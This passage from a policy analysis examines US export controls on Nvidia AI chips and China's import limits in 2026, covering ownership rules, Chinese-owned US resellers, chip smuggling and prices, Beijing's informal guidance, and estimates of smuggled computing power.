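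Neither approach does much against a determined liar. Company-1's associates allegedly filled a warehouse with replica servers, and people willing to do that can also fake an ownership chart. The new duty should work better on openly arranged deals, where the seller never asked about the real buyer but the operator would have told it.

### Names on a list, and the 50 percent rule

The Entity List is simpler to apply because a seller can search it by name, but it is also easy to avoid. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that some listed companies have traded through newly formed affiliates whose names were not on it. The list also lags behind events. Megaspeed went on a US blacklist only in late November 2026, after its group had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment.

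BIS tried to close the gap with the affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025. It extends a listed party's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, whether directly, indirectly or added together. "Listed parties" here include the Entity List, the separate Military End User List and certain people under US sanctions. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains that a company caught by the rule counts as a listed party in its turn, so the restriction passes down a chain without thinning out:

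| Ownership | Listed party's economic share | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed party owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% of B | B is covered |
| Listed party owns 49% of A, and A owns 100% of B | 49% of B | B is not covered |
| Two listed parties own 30% and 20% of C | 50% of C | C is covered, on the stricter owner's terms |

Selling one percent of the shares can therefore free a group of subsidiaries from the controls. To counter this, BIS added Red Flag 29, a warning sign that requires a seller who knows of a listed owner to find out how large that owner's stake is.

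The rule is not in force in early December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The text has not changed, and the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The timing follows a trade truce in which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing agreed to suspend its limits on rare-earth exports (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). Crowell & Moring also advises that Red Flag 29 still applies, but this is doubtful because the suspension covers the rule's changes to part 732 of the EAR, where BIS keeps its red flags.

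The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for the strongest AI chips, because a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for a B300 whether or not the parent is listed. The rule would add the most restriction for weaker chips, which an ordinary Chinese buyer can get without a licence but a listed company may not. It would also affect licence reviews, since BIS would have to judge an unlisted subsidiary as strictly as its listed owner.

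### Aivres: when the Chinese-owned company is the seller

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported on 25 November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's American customers had Chinese owners. CBS worked with C4ADS, the nonprofit that searched procurement records for grey-market chips.

One of the two, Aivres, is a Californian server maker in the top tier of Nvidia's partners. In March 2023 the US government put Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, and some associated companies on the Entity List. Aivres, then called Inspur Systems, later changed its name and is not itself on the list. Court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group, according to International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*.

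Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The reported recipients include Megaspeed and Aolani, which rent computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance. The records do not show that any restricted chip went on to China.

Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, but the ownership tests apply to buyers, and Aivres was the seller in these shipments. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States and was not an export. When Aivres shipped to Malaysia, whether it needed a licence depended on who the Malaysian customer was and whom it was buying for. The affiliates rule would not change this if it returned in January, because it covers foreign companies and Aivres is American. There is a reasonable case for barring a subsidiary of a blacklisted group from handling Blackwell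 chips at all, but that would require a different rule or an Entity List entry for Aivres itself.

The new duty might have changed a smaller deal. Aivres sold servers to an Indonesian company that rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Export-control lawyers told the Wall Street Journal, which uncovered it, that the deal complied with the rules at the time. The equipment was 32 GB200 racks, or about 83 million TPP, seven times the current threshold. Aivres would now need a licence to ship it to Indonesia and would have to ask for the operator's tenant list. Nobody seems to have hidden INF Tech's role, so asking for the list would probably have revealed it.

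PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that a former Commerce Department official told the Journal the Biden administration's last chip rule would have let the government scrutinise such customers itself. The official said the decision not to enforce the rule left companies to do their own checking. Since November 2026 the government has again done some of this checking, at least for the five countries that need licences.

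### RiCloud and the whisky importer

RiCloud AI, the other company in the CBS report, runs a data-centre business from San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Nvidia made RiCloud a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was founded, and later a "preferred" partner, which brings early access to new chips. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that Yuxing's chief executive holds a degree from a Chinese military college. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

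Some US rules treat RiCloud as American and others treat it as Chinese. Its San Jose headquarters exempts it from the country licence for Malaysia, though an exporter using that exemption must report the shipment to BIS monthly, according to Katten. But the 2023 control also covers companies with a Chinese parent, so a supplier would still need a licence to ship B300s to RiCloud in Malaysia, though not in California. A seller that read only the newer rule could ship to Malaysia without the licence it needs.

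This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. With the usual eight chips each, the servers come to about 130 million TPP. The deal closely resembles BIS's bakery example. It may have an innocent explanation, since small companies do move into AI when investors reward it, and an importer could lease servers to rent them out. But then the important customer is whoever rents from the importer, and RiCloud would have to find out who that is if the servers are outside the United States. If they stay in California, the remote access rule allows the lessee to let anyone use them without a licence.

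Nvidia's accounts also don't reliably identify the end user. In November 2025 the company began reporting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, which added $7.9 billion to 2024 billings from customers based in China. Under the new method it still counts sales to RiCloud as American, and it cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all differ.

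### New Matrix and the empty office

In another case, the US government did the checking. In November 2026, many outlets repeated that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to a Chinese company with a vacant Beijing office. For example, Mills (2026) describes approved sales to the firm in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. The original New York Times investigation, republished by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), reports that the company, New Matrix, has approval to assemble H200s into AI computers. This makes its identity more important, because an assembler passes the chips on. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* notes that its customers are unknown.

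The Times found New Matrix's listed address empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not include the company, and the property managers had no record of it. The company was only 17 months old. Its owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. In September the Times had found another approved assembler in the same state, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur.

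A young firm may have moved or may work from a contractor's factory, so an empty office does not prove that a company is a front. New Matrix may also have received no chips despite its approval, as Nvidia was selling few H200s in China. But the terms of an H200 licence rely on the customer to screen its own users, and it is hard to see how BIS could trust a company that its neighbours had never heard of to do this. If Wise Road owned half of New Matrix, the restrictions on the fund would also have applied to New Matrix under the affiliates rule, but BIS had suspended that rule.

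Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she was worried that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia was doing the checks needed to ensure that buyers kept to their licences. BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application, and Nvidia that the sales support American jobs, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the *NYT* report. Nvidia's reply doesn't address her concern. A better reply would have been that the government had vetted New Matrix and that sales to RiCloud and Aivres in California needed no licence. That would answer an accusation of breaking the law, but would still leave unexplained why Nvidia gave partner status to a ten-week-old company when no law required it to.

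### Nvidia's white list and the 51 percent condition

Nvidia had by then tightened its own checks in Asia under pressure from Washington. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had drawn up a new list of approved buyers (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). Stricter vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan excluded more than half of its previous customers there, though they could reapply after making changes. Nvidia sent inspectors to customers and called them to check that their businesses were genuine (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

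An unknown company can buy chips until BIS adds it to the Entity List, whereas under a white list it can't buy until Nvidia approves it, so a smuggler gains nothing by founding a new company. Bribing or recruiting an insider might still work. In the Taiwanese case, the false buyer was an approved Nvidia customer, and prosecutors accuse an Nvidia manager of faking the inspection of that buyer.

Nvidia also asked new cloud partners in South-East Asia to enrol in software that tracks where chips are, according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites. Enrolment does not automatically share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government, and the location would not identify the tenant.

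Nvidia's November 2026 condition, that 51 percent of a cloud provider's business be non-Chinese, closely matches BIS's 50 percent test, so the company was probably protecting itself against the 2023 rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes the limit differently, as a refusal to supply anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Chinese tenants' share of a provider's business can differ a good deal from their share of its GPUs if they pay higher prices.

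Within days, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further. They told cloud providers that they would not supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that Stan cites. For a data centre outside the five listed countries, the limits compare as follows:

| Operator's chips | Most it can rent to one Chinese company without a licence | Nvidia's condition, by chips | Sellers' condition |
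|---|---|---|---|
| 400 B200s | 200 (50 percent) | 196 | 0 |
| 10,000 B200s | 333 (3.3 percent) | 4,900 | 0 |

BIS's 50 percent test sets the legal maximum in the small data centre, and the 12 million TPP threshold sets it in the large one. The sellers' condition prevents the large operator from renting out about 3 percent of its capacity that it could legally rent. A small operator may lose half its business.

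### Why sellers refuse lawful customers

A seller's choice depends on who else wants the chip. Suppose a distributor earns $60,000 on a $600,000 server, and would face a civil penalty of $1.2 million, twice the value of the sale, if the buyer turned out to be a front. If it expects always to be caught, the sale is worth making as long as the chance of a front is below 5 percent:

60,000 ÷ 1,200,000 = 0.05

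With plenty of servers, the distributor would sell to a buyer with a 3 percent risk and expect to make $24,000. But if it has only one server and another customer carries a 1 percent risk, it would sell to that customer instead and expect to make $48,000. In a shortage, a slightly higher risk is enough for the distributor to turn away a buyer that is probably honest.

AI chips were in short supply in late 2026, so sellers lost little by refusing sales. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion without counting any data-centre sales to China, and quotes an analyst who expected North American cloud companies to absorb much of what China could not buy. Sellers could become less strict if supply caught up with demand, which is one reason not to treat their strictness as a permanent part of the controls.

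Refusing all Chinese tenants also takes less work than checking them. An operator that stays just under the legal limit has to trace each tenant's owners and measure its computing, and a seller has to trust that work. An operator that accepts no Chinese tenants has to make only one promise, which a single Chinese name on the tenant list would disprove. BIS also warns that foreign companies that help others evade the remote access rule could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. Many sellers have old deals to worry about too, because BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. Even a seller who thinks that claim is wrong has good reason to avoid more such deals.

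The sellers' condition burdens companies that the government chose not to restrict. BIS exempts recommender systems, yet if an online shop has a Chinese parent, the data centre it uses becomes an unwelcome customer. A Thai operator that rents eight chips to a Chinese carmaker's local office is far below the threshold, but has to choose between this tenant and its next delivery of chips. Operators that bought chips for Chinese demand are hit hardest, because they need new tenants for servers they already own. Even operators with no Chinese tenants pay for the checks. Katten recommends that operators screen beneficial owners, write audit and termination rights into contracts and track each customer group's computing use, and that their lenders examine all this before lending.

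An operator can appeal within the Commerce Department if BIS refuses it a licence, but a cloud company has no such procedure if a distributor turns it away. The company may never learn whether the distributor objected to a Chinese tenant or shareholder, or gave priority to a safer customer.

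## China's own limits on buying foreign chips

A Chinese company that satisfies BIS, Nvidia and the distributor still needs its own government's permission to import the chips. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, which has a customs border with the mainland, awaiting permission to enter. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, attributes the figure to two unnamed people. The Chinese ministries concerned did not comment.

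Beijing was using an import-side control, meaning that the buyer's own government limits the purchase or entry of foreign chips. The United States publishes its chip rules with exact thresholds, but China has published almost nothing about its limits on Nvidia chips. Most of what outsiders know comes from company and government sources who spoke to reporters anonymously, so most of the dates below are those of news reports, and the wording of the orders is second-hand.

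### Five kinds of limit

| Form | Who issues it | How binding it is | How outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs ban | Central authorities, through the customs service | Officers stop the chip at the border | Unnamed sources |
| Window guidance | Regulators and ministries, usually at a meeting with companies | No clear legal force, but companies rarely defy it | Unnamed sources |
| Procurement rule | Regulators, for data centres with state funding | Binding on those projects | Unnamed sources |
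| Purchase approval | The state planning agency, and for some chips the industry ministry | A company cannot import without it | Unnamed sources and suppliers' remarks to customers |
| Quota | Nobody so far; officials were considering one in January 2026 | Would bind every buyer of Nvidia chips | A single news report |

The term "window guidance" comes from central banking, where it meant the Bank of Japan's informal instructions to banks about how much to lend. A Chinese internet company could in theory ignore guidance to stop buying a chip, but it needs the same officials for its operating licences, data-centre permits and listings, so the guidance works much like a formal order.

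A quota would require companies that buy foreign chips to buy domestic ones too. Suppose a company had to buy one Chinese chip for every two H200s. To get 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, it would also have to buy 5,000 Chinese chips. If these cost $20,000 each but were worth only $14,000 each to the company, it would lose $30 million on them, or $3,000 for every H200. The quota would work like an 11 percent tariff whose proceeds went to Chinese chipmakers. A company that wanted the Chinese chips anyway would lose nothing.

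Officials have practical reasons to keep their orders vague or unwritten. In January 2026 they told companies to buy the H200 only when "necessary", without defining the word. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate way to leave room for loosening the rules later. World Trade Organization rules also generally forbid import bans and require governments to publish their trade regulations, and a spoken instruction is harder to challenge than a decree. The uncertainty hurts companies. Some Chinese server makers had reportedly placed non-refundable H200 orders before officials turned against the chip, though Nvidia denies taking payment for undelivered orders.

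### From the H20 to the state-funded data centres, 2025

On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. These are hidden functions that would let someone track the chip or shut it down remotely. The summons is one of the few steps on the public record, because the regulator announced it itself. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

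In August, Chinese officials began to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. Sales stopped, although China had issued no formal ban, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

Nvidia then offered the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that it could sell to China without a US licence. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing it and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The newspaper also reported that regulators had first asked Huawei and other Chinese designers how their products compared with Nvidia's chips for China, and had concluded that the domestic chips were about as good.

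Customs officers began checking chip shipments more strictly at major ports that autumn. The Financial Times reported in October that they at first enforced the guidance against the H20 and the 6000D, and later also looked for smuggled high-end chips.

In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. This is the broadest of the Chinese measures, because it covers every foreign maker and model of AI chip, and local governments have helped pay for a large share of the country's data centres.

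### The H200, 2026

In the month after Trump cleared the H200 for sale, officials in Beijing took several positions on it. On 7 January 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that they had told companies to pause purchases while they worked out conditions, including a possible quota. A day later Bloomberg expected them to allow commercial purchases within the quarter, but not purchases by the armed forces, government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure or state-owned companies.

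On 13 January officials called companies to meetings and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That week the authorities also told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country. One person told Reuters the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was permanent, according to the Reuters text carried in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s, and Nvidia had 700,000.

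Beijing made exceptions in the same month, approving more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In March, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that China had approved imports, and Nvidia restarted production, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. But the chips did not arrive. By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but they had held off buying after new guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China.

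Officials relaxed the limits again in July, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have a limited number of H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), buyers would also have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might stay below 200,000, while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and prioritise Chinese processors for inference.

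In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, had to approve each purchase. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, the authorities told companies to keep most of the chips the United States allowed them to buy outside the mainland. Companies could ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there.

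The two deliveries came to 20,000 chips, about 5 percent of the number Beijing had reportedly approved in January. Reported approvals are therefore a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies have. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and Beijing had still not allowed large-volume imports.

Most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong must have arrived after mid-July, when Quaggin reported that very few had reached the city or the mainland. At January's price of $27,000 each, the 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia booked only $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China between late July and late October, enough for about 89,000 H200s, so Nvidia probably still owned much of the stock when it stopped shipping.

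Most recently, in September 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance how many of Nvidia's new, weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards they wanted and for what use. It told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*. The companies ordered far more than Nvidia could make. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) reports that Nvidia, asked about the ministry's request, blamed outdated US export controls and "China's own limits on US imports". Few of the companies involved have acknowledged those limits on the record.

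### What smuggling breaks in Chinese law

A trader who brings an unlicensed B300 server into Shenzhen breaks Chinese law only if they hide or misdescribe it, or if customs has orders to stop that model.

The tax offence is the easiest to establish. China charges no tariff on servers but collects 13 percent value-added tax on imports, which comes to roughly half a million yuan on a B300 server worth $550,000. Under article 153 of the Criminal Law and the courts' guidance on it, evading 100,000 yuan is a crime for an individual, so failing to declare a single server far exceeds the threshold. If a trader declares the server truthfully and pays the tax, customs may still turn the shipment back, but a prison sentence would be hard to justify on the basis of an unpublished instruction.

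The Financial Times reported that before autumn 2025, customs officers seldom interfered with high-end chips as long as importers paid the duties. The port checks and the January order changed that, at least for large shipments. The chips waiting in Hong Kong are the best evidence that the border controls work. Some of China's richest companies want them, and they are a short drive from Shenzhen, but by early November intermediaries had brought only small quantities into the mainland.

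Export-banned chips are nonetheless sold inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that a Washington Post correspondent asked for Blackwell chips at Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen. A hesitant seller made a few calls and offered a server with eight B300s for about $3 million. He got his goods from Hong Kong and did not know where they had been before. Another seller had customers from Russia and Iran, who found it easier to fly to China and pay the markup than to obtain the chips at home. C4ADS also found restricted models in public institutions' procurement contracts.

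State bodies were therefore buying smuggled chips in the same months that regulators were telling state-funded data centres to remove foreign ones. Perhaps university computing clusters did not count as state-funded data centres, or perhaps nobody compared the purchases with the instruction. Tom's Hardware refers to several reports that the authorities "turn a blind eye", but open sale alone doesn't prove a policy. Customs cannot inspect every lorry from Hong Kong, and the Shenzhen police gain little by closing stalls to enforce US export controls.

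Tolerating small-scale smuggling would nevertheless make sense for a government that wants both computing power and a protected chip industry. Smuggled chips are so expensive that they take few sales from Huawei, and their buyers are probably companies for which no Chinese chip is good enough. The smuggling would then have some of the effect of a very high tariff, with the revenue going to smugglers instead of the state.

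### The price of a Blackwell server

| Date | Reported price in China of a server with eight B300s |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) |
| Mid-2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) |
| End of October 2026 | More than 20 million yuan (the source gives only "Blackwell") |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million |

The same server cost about $550,000 in the United States in April. Reuters' sources attributed the spring increase to demand and American enforcement, above all the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Some companies that could no longer afford to buy rented instead, for up to 190,000 yuan a month. The mid-2026 price comes from traders whom the Financial Times interviewed. They also said the price of the RTX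 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, had risen from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

The price of the H200 is better evidence of Beijing's limits than the price of the B300, because the US will license the H200 but not the B300. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. At January's price, the eight chips alone would have cost $216,000. American conditions account for part of the gap, but by late October a supply larger than all the reported deliveries was waiting across the border. Letting it in would have lowered the price sharply, so Beijing as well as Washington was keeping the H200 scarce.

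### Chipmakers, security or bargaining

The Chinese government refuses chips that its companies want, possibly because it wants to protect domestic chipmakers, fears what American chips might do, or hopes to win concessions from Washington.

Of the possible motives, protecting domestic chipmakers has the most direct evidence. Regulators asked Chinese chipmakers about their products before acting against the 6000D. They also considered a quota, demanded that buyers explain why they had not chosen a Chinese chip, and steered inference towards domestic suppliers, whose chips can handle it. These steps make little sense unless the aim was to guarantee sales for companies such as Huawei.

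The RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the 6000D, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, and buyers want it mainly for inference. Regulators made companies cancel their 6000D orders in September 2025, but a year later the industry ministry signalled approval for the 5500. A government determined to reserve inference for Chinese chips would have refused. One explanation is that officials protect domestic chipmakers only as far as those companies can meet demand. By the autumn of 2026 buyers were paying several times the American price for Nvidia servers, and an Nvidia sale no longer meant a lost sale for Huawei. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer whom Feng quotes, gave the same reason for the easing of restrictions on the H200, saying that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

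One of two security worries is that American chips contain backdoors. Officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200 because the chips must pass through US territory, where the government collects its tariff, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The worry has some basis, since members of the US Congress have proposed making chips report their location. It also fits the reported ban on the armed forces and critical infrastructure buying H200s. But it doesn't explain the rest of the record, because a backdoor would be as dangerous in a card approved in 2026 as in one refused in 2025, and training a ByteDance model in Hong Kong would be no safer than training it in Beijing. C4ADS also claims that some of the institutions buying smuggled Nvidia chips have ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors, and a government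 seriously afraid of sabotage would have stopped those purchases first.

The other worry is dependence on American suppliers. After Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025, a Chinese company that builds everything on Nvidia's hardware and software has to expect more of them. This is a good reason to limit purchases, but a government protecting its own chipmakers would adopt almost the same policy of buying as few American chips as possible until Chinese ones are good enough. The evidence doesn't show which motive is behind the limits, and officials may not distinguish between the two.

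In January, Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group thought Beijing was testing what bigger concessions it could get on US technology controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Chinese officials believed Washington was desperate to sell. Trump was due to visit China that spring, which supported both views. In April, sales of the chip were still held up because the two governments disagreed about the terms, and the May guidance was reportedly a response to an unexplained change on the American side.

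If Beijing was bargaining, it seems to have gained little. No American concession is known to have followed the January block, and Beijing let in only small batches after the leaders' meeting in May. The United States has since tightened its rules, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, so refusing that chip no longer puts pressure on anyone. Bargaining may explain the harsh wording and the timing in January 2026. Protecting domestic chipmakers, as far as the chip shortage allows, explains far more of Beijing's policy since August 2025, and security mainly explains which buyers the government excludes.

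### What gets through both sets of rules

A restricted chip can lawfully reach a Chinese data centre only if both the US and China allow it, so the stricter limit sets the maximum. According to Reuters, the US lets each approved customer buy up to 75,000 H200s, while China has let large companies such as ByteDance have about 10,000 each. If China held ten approved customers to that number, they could buy about 100,000 in total instead of the 750,000 the US would allow, and raising the US limit would not increase that total.

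| Chip | United States, early December 2026 | China, early December 2026 | Who obtains it lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Presumes denial | Bars them from state-funded data centres; no general ban on record | Nobody in China |
| Nvidia H200 | Licence, case by case | NDRC approval, case by case | A few large internet companies, until Nvidia stopped shipping |
| Nvidia H20 | Licence needed | Has discouraged it since August 2025 | Almost nobody |
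| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | No licence for an ordinary buyer | Industry ministry reviews purchase plans and has signalled approval | Large internet companies, as far as Nvidia can supply them |
| Huawei Ascend and other domestic accelerators | Warns users of a possible breach | Encourages them; requires domestic chips in state-funded data centres | Any buyer that can get them |

Large internet companies do best under this arrangement because they can both lobby the planning agency and win American approval. State-funded data centres must rely on Chinese chips. Small start-ups have neither a US licence nor Beijing's attention, so they must choose between domestic, smuggled and rented chips.

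Chinese and US rules also conflict over where the chips can be located. Beijing wants companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, while BIS presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company applies to put them in Malaysia or almost anywhere else abroad. That leaves Hong Kong, which the United States treats as part of China but which lies outside the mainland's customs border. Hong Kong is short of data-centre space and electricity. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 780 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces.

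None of the reported Chinese measures applies to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting in Malaysia suited Beijing's policy as well as the companies, because they could train on Blackwells without Nvidia selling anything into the Chinese market. The remote access rule targeted this arrangement.

### The threat of countermeasures

China responded to the remote access rule on 17 November 2026, the day after the Commerce Department announced it. A commerce ministry spokesperson called on the United States to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for the application of American law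 in other countries. Neither ministry specified a countermeasure or a deadline.

Chinese academics made more specific objections. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times, a state newspaper, that the exemption for American companies showed commercial motives behind the security argument. He has a point, because the rule treats American cloud companies much better than their local rivals. Beijing's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is weaker, because China's own rare-earth rules of October 2025, now suspended, claimed authority over goods made in other countries with small amounts of Chinese material.

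Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen two days after the threat. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that China's account of the talks did not mention chips. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing saw the new controls as the work of one camp in a divided administration and hoped Trump would restrain that camp.

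On 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, passing up an easy chance to retaliate. The ban, which China had imposed in December 2024 in response to earlier chip controls, was due to return on 27 November. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and would base its response on how badly the rule hurt Chinese companies.

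On 30 November China imposed controls on exports of certain advanced robots and their components to all destinations, citing national security. The next day the commerce ministry again criticised the American limits on remote access and advanced chipmaking, in a statement mainly about a US warning to investors, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. By early December 2026 Beijing had not described the robot controls or any other measure as retaliation for the remote access rule.

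Refusing more Nvidia chips would be a poor way for China to carry out its threat to retaliate, because it already refuses most of them and its companies need the rest. China has more power over the United States through minerals. Its suspensions of its gallium ban and newer rare-earth controls now run to 10 January 2027, as does the American suspension of the affiliates rule. Beijing could retaliate by letting its own suspensions lapse that day, without announcing anything new.

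## How much computing power is at stake, and what buyers do when a route closes

How badly the remote access rule hurts Chinese companies depends on how much of their computing power comes from rented and smuggled chips, and on what they can use instead. Nobody publishes a count of rented or smuggled chips, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies seldom name their customers.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that China gets 24 percent of its AI computing power from chips rented abroad and another 22 percent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates the smuggled share at about a third, and possibly more than half.

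Such studies measure computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. A B200 counts for about 2.5 and an H20 for 0.15. Like TPP, the unit has the weakness of ignoring memory.

### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI made two estimates, one from chips that left lawful trade and one from chips on sale in China. For the first, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro's Company-1 accounted for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch then discounted allegations that might be false or exaggerated and scaled up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that outsiders detect about a quarter of the trade, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find similar rates, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80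 percent. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange smuggling without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000.

Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, and estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than the range of either original estimate, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. But several of the same deals appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets depend on what a few reporters found.

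The Megaspeed figure is also uncertain. It is based on the gap between the 136,000 GPUs that the company imported and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia catalogued at its sites. If the rest turn up in Malaysian warehouses during Megaspeed's promised census, the alleged total will fall by 39 percent.

An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the estimates ranged from 1 to 40 percent.

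ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses CNAS's figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro indictment raised its median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch also took its dealer method from CNAS. The three estimates are fairly close, but they share so much evidence and method that their agreement adds little confidence.

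### Counting rented chips

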